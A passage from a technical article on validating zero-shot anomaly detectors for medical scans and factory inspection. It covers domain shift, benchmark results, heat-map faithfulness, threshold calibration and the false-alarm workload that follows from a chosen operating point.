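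F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, has the same weakness. Park and colleagues report an F1 of 0.667 on Head CT for Claude 3.5, an older chat model. The model had 100% sensitivity and 50% positive predictive value, so it must have flagged all 200 images. If 1% of the images had been abnormal, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.02.

If a team knows the true prevalence, it can use Bayes' formula to calculate positive predictive value from an enriched set. The consecutive sample can supply that prevalence. It also provides normal cases for measuring specificity, including those with old injuries, implants or poor image quality, which people tend to leave out when they pick cases by hand.

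## Testing transfer to a new site, scanner, product or machine

The same detector can do well on one hospital's scans and fail on another's. The second hospital may have a different make of scanner or save thinner slices. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A detector based on CLIP undergoes a domain shift at almost every site, because CLIP was trained on captioned web images rather than on scans or pictures of factory parts.

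### Changing one factor at a time

Testers measure performance in a baseline setting, then change one factor, such as the camera, while keeping the model, text prompts and preprocessing the same. For example, a factory can photograph the same 200 parts under each lamp and with each camera. Since the parts stay the same, any change in the results comes from the imaging.

Hospitals have less freedom, because they can't justify giving patients extra CT scans just to compare scanners. They can reconstruct the same raw CT data with different settings, but scanners usually keep raw data only briefly, so the team has to arrange to save it beforehand. Healthy volunteers can have MRI scans on several machines, which reveals extra false alarms but not extra misses. For everything else, the team has to compare different patients, matched by type of abnormality and reason for the scan. Otherwise, a hospital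 whose patients have more advanced disease will seem to have the better scanner.

MVTec AD 2, an industrial benchmark, shows the same objects under at least four lighting conditions, including too little and too much light. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) used it to test INP-Former, a detector that is not zero-shot because it trains on normal images of the target products. With the detector's default settings, underexposure lowered image AUROC by 0.040, while overexposure made little difference.

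Another change of lighting lowered image AUROC by only 0.017 but lowered AU-PRO by 0.093. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect the heat map covers while few normal pixels are wrongly marked. The detector still ranked the images about as well, but its heat maps became less useful for locating defects. The same lighting name can also refer to different conditions for different products in the benchmark, so a factory should record the actual lamp, angle and exposure.

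Detectors that perform similarly well in the baseline setting can react very differently to a change in conditions. Liang and Osorio Rivera list published results for two trained detectors on the benchmark's hidden test images. At the same image size, PatchCore had an AU-PRO of 0.419 and EfficientAD-S 0.400. Under mixed lighting, PatchCore fell to 0.358 and EfficientAD-S to 0.253. A third detector, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its AU-PRO, according to *SuperAD* (2025). A buyer who tested only under standard lighting would have had little reason to prefer PatchCore.

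Each setting needs enough images of its own. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of *A*, measured on n₁ abnormal and n₀ normal cases, is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For each product and lighting condition, the public part of MVTec AD 2 has 15 anomalous images and between 4 and 12 normal ones. With 15 anomalous and 12 normal images, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.90. With 100 images of each kind, the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.77. If testers photograph the same parts in both settings, they can estimate the difference in AUROC more precisely by resampling parts and keeping each part's images together.

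The test report should give the result for every setting, along with the mean and the worst result. Testers should retest the worst setting on new images, because when there are many settings, one will look bad by chance. If a detector had a true AUROC of 0.90 in all ten settings and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate would average about 0.85.

Testing factors separately can miss problems caused by combinations, such as a dim lamp that matters only for dark products. The last step is therefore to run the detector at the new site exactly as staff would use it, with all the differences present at once. If it fails, the earlier tests help explain why.

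### New products and harder images

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) created the benchmark in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the best detectors often differed by less than one percentage point on older benchmarks. It has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, including transparent and overlapping objects, products that normally vary a lot in appearance, and extremely small defects. The best methods they tried averaged below 0.60 in AU-PRO. MVTec, which publishes the dataset, keeps the answers for some test images secret and scores submissions on its own server, so developers can't tune their models to those answers. The dataset's licence forbids commercial use, so a vendor can't simply adopt it for product testing.

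Three detectors that did very well on the original MVTec AD did poorly on the new benchmark. One of them, Aqeel and colleagues' AVA-DINO, trains on labelled defects from another industrial dataset, VisA. The figures are image AUROCs averaged over products.

| Detector | What it had from the target product | MVTec AD | MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash | Its name | 0.924 | 0.668 |
| AVA-DINO | Its name | 0.935 | 0.594 |
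| INP-Former | Normal training images | 0.997 | 0.634 |

INP-Former's performance fell even though it had trained on normal images of the new products. A lack of target data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the images themselves must be much harder. *ISP-AD*, which presents a dataset of screen-printing defects from a factory floor, argues that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions, which leads people to overestimate how well detectors will work in real factories.

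Performance also varies widely between products, which the averages don't show. In Lee's preregistered study, Clef-flash scored only 0.517 on the pills in MVTec AD, close to chance, despite its high average. A drug manufacturer that relied on the average would have chosen a detector that hardly works on pills. On VisA, Clef-flash averaged 0.847. On MVTec AD 2, across all lighting conditions, a larger model from the same vendor had an AUROC 0.094 lower than Clef-flash's.

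Liang and Osorio Rivera also tested an INP-Former model trained on a third industrial dataset, Real-IAD, without adapting it. It scored 0.692 on MVTec AD and 0.515 on VisA, compared with 0.997 and 0.989 after full training on each benchmark. But AnomalyVFM, which Fučka and colleagues trained on synthetic defects, reached 0.949 and 0.936 on the same two benchmarks without any images from them. Detectors can therefore transfer well to new products, at least when the images are clear, but how well they do so depends heavily on the method.

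### New machines and operating conditions

Many factories monitor machines by their vibration. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses vibration signals and a description of the bearing, its speed and its load to classify the bearing as normal or as having one of four types of fault. Zou and colleagues used ten public datasets of bearing recordings.

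When the ten datasets were mixed and the recordings split at random, the model identified the condition correctly 99.4% of the time and told normal from faulty 99.8% of the time. The model was then trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, with each dataset held out in turn. The second test is zero-shot in the looser sense, because the model had trained on labelled faults from other machines.

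| Test | Correct diagnosis | Normal or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets mixed | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| New machine, mean of ten | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| New machine, worst | 20.3% | 62.8% |
| New machine, best | 63.3% | 91.2% |

Diagnostic accuracy was below 50% on nine of the ten new machines. The worst result was about what random guessing among the five possible answers would give. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model can't yet diagnose a new machine reliably. They suggest that it has still learned some general signs of a healthy bearing, such as a smooth signal without sharp impacts.

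That explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures are not enough to establish it, because they depend on how many of the recordings showed faults. Before relying on such a detector, an engineer needs its sensitivity and specificity on each machine.

In another test, Zou and colleagues held out one speed or load at a time and left the machine's other recordings in the training data. This is easier than transferring to a new machine, and accuracy was often above 80%. In one dataset, the model scored 100% at four held-out loads but 54.5% at the highest. The mean of the five scores is 90.9%, which would look acceptable if reported alone.

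Zou and colleagues found that the model was weakest at the edges of the range it had trained on, especially at high speed, where resonances can change the whole vibration pattern. But on the HUST dataset, accuracy was lower at one speed inside the range (56.8%) than at either the lowest speed (87.8%) or the highest (62.9%). An operator therefore can't assume the model is safe across the range after testing only the two extremes.

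Fine-tuning on a little data from the new machine can greatly improve accuracy, but the gain varies. On the machine with the worst result, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 95.6% after training on five labelled samples of each condition, taken at up to three combinations of speed and load. On HUST, the same procedure raised it only from 28.4% to 57.4%. The fine-tuned detector needs its own validation, and the operator of a new turbine is unlikely to have recordings of every fault to train on.

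### From factory images to medical scans

The best evidence for zero-shot transfer comes from detectors that were trained on industrial defects and then worked on medical scans. Fučka and colleagues did not train AnomalyVFM on medical anomalies, yet it had an image AUROC of 0.948 on Head CT, 0.929 on Brain MRI and 0.944 on Br35H. Ji and colleagues trained their detector, CEAR, on anomalies from VisA, and it reached 0.962 on Br35H. Models trained on defects such as cracks and stains can evidently detect many brain tumours in these images.

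Ji and colleagues compared CEAR with six other detectors on Br35H and on chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients and healthy people. The detectors did much worse on the X-rays.

| Detector | Brain tumours on MRI (Br35H) | COVID-19 on chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | 0.805 | 0.644 |
| APRIL-GAN | 0.931 | 0.155 |
| CLIP-AD | 0.960 | 0.625 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.973 | 0.801 |
| AdaCLIP | 0.957 | 0.645 |
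| VisualAD | 0.944 | 0.438 |
| CEAR | 0.962 | 0.648 |

Every detector did worse on the X-rays, and results on one task were a poor guide to results on the other. APRIL-GAN and VisualAD performed almost equally well on brain tumours but very differently on COVID-19.

APRIL-GAN's AUROC of 0.155 is far below chance. When a healthy X-ray was paired with a diseased one, the detector gave the healthy X-ray the higher anomaly score about 85% of the time. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.845, but a hospital would need labelled X-rays to know that it should reverse them, and the reversed detector might then fail on another disease.

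This comparison changes the organ, the imaging method and the disease at once, so any of them could have caused the drop. To find out which, a team could test the detector on chest X-rays of another disease, such as a collapsed lung, and then on CT scans of COVID-19. If it found collapsed lungs easily, the likely problem would be the faint, spread-out shadows of COVID-19 rather than X-rays in general.

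Localisation also transfers to some extent. AVA-DINO had pixel-level AUROCs of 0.829, 0.906 and 0.907 on three sets of colon polyp images, and AnomalyVFM averaged 0.900 over six medical datasets. Pixel-level AUROC can overstate a detector's performance because most pixels are background that is easy to classify. On the set where AVA-DINO's AUROC was 0.829, its pixel-level F1 was only 0.423 even at the best threshold.

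*MedSAD-CLIP* (2026) directly measured the overlap between the marked region and the lesion with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Three zero-shot detectors (AdaCLIP, AA-CLIP and AnomalyCLIP) scored mostly below 0.5 on four medical datasets. If the two areas are equal, a score of 0.5 means that half the lesion is unmarked. That may be accurate enough to direct a radiologist's attention, but not to measure a tumour.

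There is less evidence about transfer between hospitals. *RadPRISM* (2026), a model that learned from radiology reports, was tested on chest X-rays from Stanford, outside the institution where it was trained. Its mean AUROC was 0.861, ranging from 0.973 for a collapsed lung to 0.767 for fractures. This is encouraging, but RadPRISM was trained on radiology images and detects named findings, so the result isn't evidence that a detector with no medical training can transfer between hospitals.

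Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) report a less successful transfer in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* They trained models to match chest X-rays with text using one collection, PadChest, and tested them on another, OpenI. For each X-ray, the models ranked 6,800 candidate texts. The right text was in the top ten about 0.2% of the time, barely better than the 0.15% expected by chance. The test was harsh because several X-rays can share nearly identical text and only one match counted. The models also did poorly on PadChest itself, so the change of collection can't fully explain the poor results.

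With so little evidence, a hospital that wants to use a zero-shot detector should assume nobody has tested it on comparable scans and run the test itself.

### Heat maps and the decision behind them

When a detector flags an image from a new site, people naturally look at the heat map to check that the detector responded to the right thing. Lee tested whether such a map can be trusted for this. Clef-flash consists of a large multimodal backbone model and a small decision head that turns the backbone's output into a probability. The head assigns an attention weight to each part of the image, and explanation software can display these weights as a heat map.

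On defective MVTec AD images, the head's attention had an average pixel-level AUROC of 0.391, so the defect usually received less attention than the rest of the image. A fixed blob in the centre of every image scored 0.760. The model was still good at telling defective images from normal ones.

Lee then blocked the head from attending to any part of the image, and no decisions changed at the default threshold. The head relies on a few summary vectors that the backbone has already computed. The heat map therefore shows a calculation that has almost no effect on the decision.

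To find out what influenced the model's answer, Lee replaced the defect with matching pieces from a picture of a normal part. This reversed 76.2% of the correct detections, while replacing an equal number of pieces elsewhere reversed only 3.4%. On these images, the model's correct detections usually depended on the defect, even though its heat map was misleading.

A heat map can look convincing without explaining the detector's decision. The backbone's own attention matched the defects well, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.863, but it was almost unrelated to how much the decision changed when Lee replaced each piece (a correlation of 0.03). The AUROC fell to 0.314 when Lee removed the text about inspection and asked whether the image was in colour. Lee also retrained the head to produce maps that scored 0.896, but these too were unrelated to each piece's effect on the decision. A vendor could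 do the same and offer attractive heat maps that don't explain the detector's decisions.

*XBench* (2025) compared seven vision-language models on chest X-rays and found that classification and localisation performance were strongly correlated (R² = 0.92). This supports using localisation to compare models, but it doesn't establish that any particular localisation map explains a decision. For most findings, all seven models scored below 50% on a test of whether the map's highest point fell inside the marked abnormality.

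Testers can repeat Lee's replacement experiment with their own images. They replace the abnormal area with normal material, measure how far the anomaly score drops, and compare this with the effect of replacing an equally large area elsewhere. The patch has to blend in, because a visible edge can look abnormal. Blending is harder with scans than with identical parts, although the mirrored area from the healthy side may work for some brain scans.

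### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector's AUROC is low at a new site, the team can't work out what to fix from that score alone. They can often identify the likely cause from the pattern of errors, then confirm it with a small experiment.

| Cause | Symptom | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal variation read as abnormal | False alarms cluster on one product or anatomical feature | Give the detector a few confirmed normal images and see whether the false alarms fall |
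| Detail lost at low resolution | Misses are mostly small or faint abnormalities | Crop the image around a known abnormality and score it again |
| Anomalies defined by context | The detector finds damage but misses absent or misplaced components | Remove a component from a good part and compare the scores |
| Prompt wording | The ranking of the same images changes with the phrases | Run several paraphrases written before the test |
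| Shortcuts | Sensitivity falls in patients without tubes, or on images without markers | Cover the tube or marker and score the image again |

Normal variation is a particular problem in medicine because healthy anatomy differs greatly between organs and imaging methods, according to *Beyond Static Anchors*. Factories have the same problem with products such as printed patterns, whose permitted design varies. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a version of their detector without its second image encoder kept marking the normal ring of a metal nut as anomalous after they increased the image size. The team can use reference images if they solve the problem, but the detector is then few-shot.

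A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss small defects. INP-Former scored 0.997 on MVTec AD, but when Liang and Osorio Rivera set one threshold for all products, only 63.6% of the 250 smallest defects exceeded it. Some of these misses may be due to differences between products rather than defect size. Lee's results also suggest that resolution matters. Clef-flash was 0.021 ahead of WinCLIP on MVTec AD at 512 by 512 pixels but 0.027 behind at 256 by 256, a loss of nearly 0.05. Ji and colleagues raised CEAR's image AUROC on VisA from 0.822 to 0.848 by increasing the input from 448 to 672 pixels a side.

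Higher resolution does not reveal some anomalies, because every part of the image looks normal on its own. MVTec's LOCO dataset includes these logical anomalies, such as a permitted object in the wrong place. A medical equivalent would be a chest X-ray with the heart on the right side. Clef-flash ranked logical anomalies no better than chance until Lee added one sentence describing the normal composition, which suggests that the model lacked information about what belonged in the picture. A user can write that sentence for a box of fixed parts, but writing one for the human chest would be much harder.

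Wording affects some models more than others. Rephrasing the question changed Clef-flash's AUROC on MVTec AD by at most 0.006, but new phrases made a much larger difference to Figueira and colleagues' detector on Head CT. The team should report the range of results across all its paraphrases, but judge the detector on the wording it fixed beforehand.

Shortcuts are the most dangerous cause because they can make a detector score well. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of whom already have a chest drain, and 100 healthy people, 5 of whom have a tube for another reason. A detector that responds only to tubes would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It would miss all 20 untreated patients, who need the alert most.

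Bouaziz and colleagues found signs of this risk in chest X-ray models. A simple classifier could recover information about where in the dataset an image came from using only the models' image vectors. The models' heat maps were also harder to interpret when the X-ray showed many medical devices. Neither finding proves that the models used a shortcut, so testers need to cover the devices in the images and measure how the score changes. They should also report sensitivity separately for patients with and without devices.

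If the team finds the cause and changes the detector, the next test should use images from the site where the detector failed. If the team can't fix the problem, the intended use has to exclude that scanner, product or operating condition, and the software should automatically reject images from it where possible. A warning in the manual is weaker protection because the person who installs a new lamp or scanner may never read it.

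## Setting the threshold and predicting the false alarms

Before a site uses a detector, someone has to choose the anomaly score above which the detector flags an image. This threshold determines how many abnormalities the detector misses and how many false alarms staff have to check, neither of which can be calculated from the AUROC alone.

### How a good ranking can produce bad decisions

Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of normal images then catches only 50% of abnormal ones, so a factory that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would miss half its defects despite the high AUROC. Allowing 5% false alarms raises sensitivity to 75%, and allowing 10% raises it to 85%.

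The threshold can also stop working when conditions change. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 0.95 because the images keep the same order. But the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. If the camera lowers every score by the same amount, sensitivity falls from 50% to 16%.

By default, Clef-flash classifies a part as defective when it assigns "true" a higher probability than "false", which amounts to a threshold of 50%. That threshold makes sense only if the probabilities are roughly right. Clef-flash's were far too low for defective parts, so it missed more than half of them on MVTec AD despite an AUROC of 0.924. Lee set a new threshold from thirty normal images, which raised sensitivity to 71.2% with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Using those images made the system few-shot, so validation also has to cover how the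 site collects them.

Results can be unstable even with local images. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested a detector that compares screen-printed parts with stored normal images. On one type of image, its AUROC averaged 0.974, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 70.7% of small point defects. Across three runs with different normal images, AUROC varied by about 0.006, while sensitivity to the point defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

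### What each method needs

| Method | What the site supplies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold frozen on other products | Nothing | Normal images at the site score like those used to set the threshold |
| Quantile of local normal scores | Confirmed normal images | The images are independent and resemble future normal ones |
| Conformal calibration | Confirmed normal images | Calibration images and future normal images are interchangeable |
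| Score correction for each operating condition | Normal examples from every condition | The software can recognise the condition, and the examples represent it well |
| Two thresholds with abstention | Labelled normal and abnormal images, and experts to review uncertain cases | The labelled images resemble future ones, and the experts have time |

Only a threshold frozen on other products keeps the whole system zero-shot.

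### Freezing the threshold on other products

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeZSAD*, tested a zero-shot detector with a preset threshold. They used AnomalyVFM, the detector trained on synthetic defects. Their threshold flagged 30 of 608 normal images (4.9%) from the industrial dataset Real-IAD. They then applied the same threshold to three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Abnormal images missed | Normal images flagged |
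|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.964 | 19.9% | 10.7% |
| VisA | 0.929 | 46.8% | 10.3% |
| MVTec AD 2 | 0.677 | 80.4% | 1.4% |

The false-positive rate was about twice the intended 4.9% on two benchmarks but only 1.4% on MVTec AD 2, where the detector missed four defects in five. The MVTec AD 2 error is more dangerous because a factory notices false alarms straight away but may not learn of a missed defect until a customer returns the part. Staff who saw so few false alarms could easily conclude that the detector was working well.

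Cho and colleagues mainly wanted to compress the detector so that it could run on small, cheap chips. One common compression method lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD only from 0.964 to 0.962, but the false-positive rate fell from 10.7% to 5.5% and the miss rate rose from 19.9% to 22.2%, even though they had reset the threshold for the compressed version by the same rule. A vendor who moves a validated detector to a different chip therefore has to measure its operating point again. Cho and colleagues also say that thresholds need validation at the installation site.

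*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) shows that when a vendor collects images from other products to solve this problem, the number of products matters more than the number of images. In the worst case, a threshold flags every normal image of some products and none of the normal images of the others. Each product then counts as a single trial, and the arithmetic is the same as in the 29-out-of-29 rule for flaws.

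Even with no false alarms, the vendor needs 14 products to support an average false-positive rate of at most 20%, 29 products for 10%, and 59 for 5%. The procedure that Thai and Nguyen fixed in advance would need at least 60, 240 and 958 products for the same limits. Their benchmarks had only three or four products left for this final check, so the procedure did not set a threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried.

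Counting images instead of products gave a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases on the same data. Those thresholds are guaranteed for the mix of products in the archive, but not for a new product. A vendor with 10,000 images of five products has a sample of only five from which to judge a sixth. The calculation also assumes that the products are a random sample, but vendors usually test whatever their existing customers make.

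### Using local normal images

A site can avoid the problem of unfamiliar products by setting the threshold with its own images. In the simplest version, the team scores 30 confirmed normal parts and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the parts are independent and nothing changes, the next normal part is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31 scores. The chance that it scores highest, and so causes a false alarm, is 1/31, or 3.2%.

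That figure is an average over many factories using the same rule. A single factory could be unlucky and draw 30 parts with unusually low scores. Its threshold would have a false-positive rate above 9.5% only if none of the 30 came from the highest-scoring 9.5% of normal parts, and the chance of that is 0.905³⁰, or 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

By the same reasoning, about one factory in five would have a rate above 5% (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Lee's measured rate of 3.6% is an average over the products in MVTec AD, so the rate for a single product could be much higher.

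The site needs more normal images to support a lower limit on the false-positive rate. Deng calculates that 95% confidence requires at least 59 images for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

With more images than the minimum, the team can set the threshold below the highest score and catch more defects. For a limit of 10% and 150 images, Deng could use the ninth-highest score. The expected false-positive rate is then 9/151, or 6.0%. In nine comparisons, the average rates on fresh normal images ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%.

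A 95% guarantee still allows some thresholds to fail. Deng also tested two detectors on magnetic tiles, setting each detector's threshold three times. One of the six thresholds flagged 12.3% of 786 fresh normal images, although the limit was 10%. The other two thresholds for the same detector flagged 4.8% and 5.2%. A site that sets its threshold once can't tell whether it exceeds the limit until it tests more normal images.

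The calculation also fails if the images aren't independent. Thirty photographs from one production batch share material, tooling and lighting, so the team may learn little from them about next week's parts. If the detector scores each slice of a CT scan, the team should set the threshold from each normal scan's highest slice score, because one high-scoring slice is enough to flag the whole scan.

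Someone also has to confirm that the images labeled normal show no defects. If 1% of parts are defective, an unchecked sample of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one defect. A defect with a high score would raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss similar defects. *SPARC* (2026), a method that adapts detectors using a few local images, still improved image AUROC when anomalies replaced three of its eight normal images. This is encouraging for ranking, but a threshold set at the highest score is much more sensitive to contamination because a single image determines it.

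### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns an anomaly score, *s*, into a rank among *k* normal calibration images:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (k + 1)

The detector flags the image if *p* is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. With 30 normal images and a rate of 1/31, it flags any image that scores higher than all of them.

Conformal calibration limits the average false-positive rate over many repetitions, while Deng's method limits the rate of an individual threshold with 95% confidence. With 19 normal images, conformal calibration can limit the average rate to 5%, but the 95% upper bound on the rate at one site is 14.6%. A hospital that will set its threshold only once should care more about the upper bound.

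Very small samples also limit which false alarm rates can be chosen. With *k* normal images, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*k* + 1), so a detector with four normal images flags nothing if the rate is set below 20%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 images.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and future normal images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Thai and Nguyen broke this assumption by adding random noise to the test images, using an approximate conformal method with four clean normal images per product. At a target false alarm rate of 20%, the detector flagged 34.1% of the normal images in MVTec AD. On VisA, the same noise left the false alarm rate below the target, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

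In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used conformal thresholds for a robot that reads industrial gauges, but didn't claim a formal guarantee because they couldn't assume exchangeability. Their detector was trained on videos of gauges, so it was not zero-shot. With the score they considered most reliable, it recognised 91% of 53 anomalous videos with thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. It recognised 77% at the 95th percentile and none at the highest calibration score.

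If the team sets the threshold at the highest of 30 normal scores, one odd but acceptable part can push it above the scores of nearly all defects. Normal images alone can limit false alarms, but the team needs confirmed abnormal cases to find out how many the detector will miss.

### Correcting scores for each operating condition

A healthy machine may sound different at high speed, so a single threshold can produce constant alarms at one speed and none at another. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration* (Mkrtchian, 2026) proposes a correction for such differences. In the public challenge Mkrtchian used, each machine comes with 990 normal recordings from one set of conditions and only 10 from another. The detector must apply one threshold to all new recordings, which aren't labeled by condition.

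The method, DACo, estimates the condition from the recording's similarity to the normal examples. It then replaces the raw score with its rank among normal scores from that condition. Ten recordings give only a crude ranking, so DACo can blend it with the ranking among all 1,000:

blended rank = (n × rank within the condition + m × rank among all recordings) / (n + m)

Here *n* is the number of recordings from the condition, and *m* controls how the two rankings are blended. Both rankings count equally when *n* = 10 and *m* = 10, and only the ranking within the condition counts when *m* = 0.

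With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 10%, the correction cut the difference in actual rates between the two conditions from 31 to 16 percentage points, averaged over 15 machines. The actual false-positive rate was still about 21%, because the test recordings came from different sessions.

The correction also made detection much worse on one toy car when its anomalies were compared with normal recordings from the large set. AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.352 in that comparison, although it rose from 0.590 to 0.845 against normal recordings from the small set. Mkrtchian found that only 6% of the car's anomalies scored above the highest of the ten normal recordings in the small set. The correction therefore gave many anomalies lower scores than normal sounds from the large set. Anyone using such a correction should measure the results for each machine, because a failure like this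 does not show up in the average over 15 machines.

### Two thresholds with expert review between them

A detector can also use two thresholds, passing images that score below the lower one, flagging those that score above the higher one, and sending the uncertain cases in between to an expert. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) did this in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* with infrared images of tower-mounted solar receivers, whose tubes can become blocked or deformed.

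They tried many pairs of thresholds on labelled images. They kept only pairs for which a statistical test, corrected for the number of pairs tried, supported a false-positive rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. From these they chose the pair with the smallest sum of miss rate, false-positive rate and abstention rate. If no pair passed the test, the expert would have to review everything.

Over five months of data from one plant and six from another, the false-positive rate stayed within the limit and the detector rarely abstained. This is better evidence than a benchmark because the thresholds worked for months on new data. However, the detector had trained on images from the plants, and a model trained on one plant did worse on the other. A zero-shot detector could use the same procedure, but its normal and abnormal scores might overlap so much that it would send most images to the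 expert.

The sum that Estievenart and colleagues minimise implicitly weighs missed anomalies against expert reviews. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are anomalous. One percentage point of the miss rate is then one anomaly, while one point of the abstention rate is 100 expert reviews. Adding the two rates with equal weight treats one missed anomaly as no worse than 100 reviews, which may give far too little weight to a missed anomaly in a safety-critical part.

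This method doesn't count an anomaly sent to the expert as a miss, so a vendor can lower the reported miss rate just by making the detector abstain more often. In its draft guidance, the FDA raises a similar concern about software that rejects difficult images. Testers should therefore report how many normal and abnormal cases the detector sent to the expert, and how many of those the expert judged correctly.

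### From an operating point to a day's work

Aidoc's triage software flagged abdominal and pelvic abscesses with a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 95.7%. Suppose a hospital runs it on 10,000 scans, of which 2% show an abscess. The software would correctly flag 190 of the 200 abscesses and wrongly flag about 421 of the other 9,800 scans. About 31% of its flags would be correct (190/611), which is its positive predictive value at this prevalence.

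The table applies the two most extreme of Aidoc's alternative thresholds to the same 10,000 scans.

| Threshold for abscess | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abscesses not flagged | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | 99.3% | 87.2% | 1 | 1,254 | 14% |
| Default | 95.0% | 95.7% | 10 | 421 | 31% |
| Highest specificity | 94.2% | 98.6% | 12 | 137 | 58% |

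The software looks for eleven findings at once, so a scan has eleven chances of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that a scan with none of the findings gets no false flag is the product of the eleven specificities in the FDA's summary:

0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × 0.963 × 0.969 × 0.960 × 0.993 × 0.986 × 0.986 × 0.993 × 0.964 ≈ 0.76

About 24% of such scans would therefore get at least one false flag, even though every specificity is above 95%. A hospital that reads 200 of these scans a day would get false flags on about 47 of them. The share of scans with a false flag would rise to about 56% if every finding used its highest-sensitivity threshold, and fall to about 3.5% if every finding used its highest-specificity threshold.

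The true figure could be much lower, because a blurred scan or an inflamed bowel might trigger several false flags at once, leaving fewer scans affected. At the default thresholds, 4.3% of scans would have a false flag if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 26.6% would if they never overlapped. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case for these specificities.

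The specificities are uncertain. Each estimate comes from 126 to 141 scans without the finding, and Aidoc selected those scans for a study instead of taking them as they arrived. At the highest-specificity thresholds, seven of the eleven estimates are exactly 100%, but their lower confidence limits are about 97%, so the figure of 3.5% is probably too low. On the other hand, a scan of the chest alone can't produce a false flag for a broken pelvis. A hospital can measure the rate directly by running the software on a few hundred consecutive scans and counting how many get a false flag.

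Small differences in the false-positive rate matter even more in factories, where defects can be very rare. Suppose a line makes 20,000 parts a day, 20 of them defective, and uses a detector with 95% sensitivity. If the threshold is the highest score among 30 normal parts, the detector would be expected to flag 19 defective parts and about 645 normal ones. At 30 seconds per flagged part, an inspector would need about five and a half hours to check them. If the false-positive rate were at its upper bound of 9.5%, inspection would take 16 hours. The factory can't plan its staffing with that much uncertainty, which is a practical reason to collect several hundred normal images.

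### Weighing misses against false alarms

A threshold is a decision about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss. If the team can put a cost on each, the expected cost per case is:

cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

The team calculates the expected harm from misses and false alarms at each candidate threshold and chooses the threshold where it is lowest. The team can weigh the two errors by agreeing on how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, without assigning either a monetary value.

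For abscesses, moving from the highest-specificity threshold to the highest-sensitivity one avoids about 10 misses and adds about 1,117 false flags, or roughly 110 per miss avoided. If one miss is worse than 110 false flags, the highest-sensitivity threshold is better. On these numbers, the default is never the best of the three, however misses are weighed against false flags. But the difference in sensitivity between the default and the highest-specificity threshold comes from one patient among 139, so a hospital shouldn't reject the default on this evidence alone.

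The harm from a miss depends on how people use the detector. When triage software misses an abscess, the scan waits its normal turn and a radiologist still reads it. If a factory ships every part that the detector passes, a missed crack may reach an aircraft. The same detector could reasonably have a much lower threshold in the factory than in the hospital. The people responsible for patients or equipment should choose the threshold, because a developer can't know how much harm a delay or a false alarm would do at each site. Estievenart and colleagues make a similar point about solar plants, where one operator may prefer to send out a maintenance team rather than risk having to replace part of the tower.

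If a detector gives well-calibrated probabilities, the calculation is simpler. It should flag a case when the probability of an abnormality exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with an anomaly probability above 1%. A default threshold of 50%, like Clef-flash's, is appropriate only if the two errors are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or safety inspection. If the probabilities aren't well calibrated, the team has to compare the miss and false alarm rates measured at different thresholds instead.

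Choosing the threshold with the best F1 avoids an explicit discussion of how to weigh missed defects against false alarms. But F1 depends on prevalence, so the best threshold on a benchmark where half the images are defective is likely to be far too low for a production line where one part in a thousand is defective.

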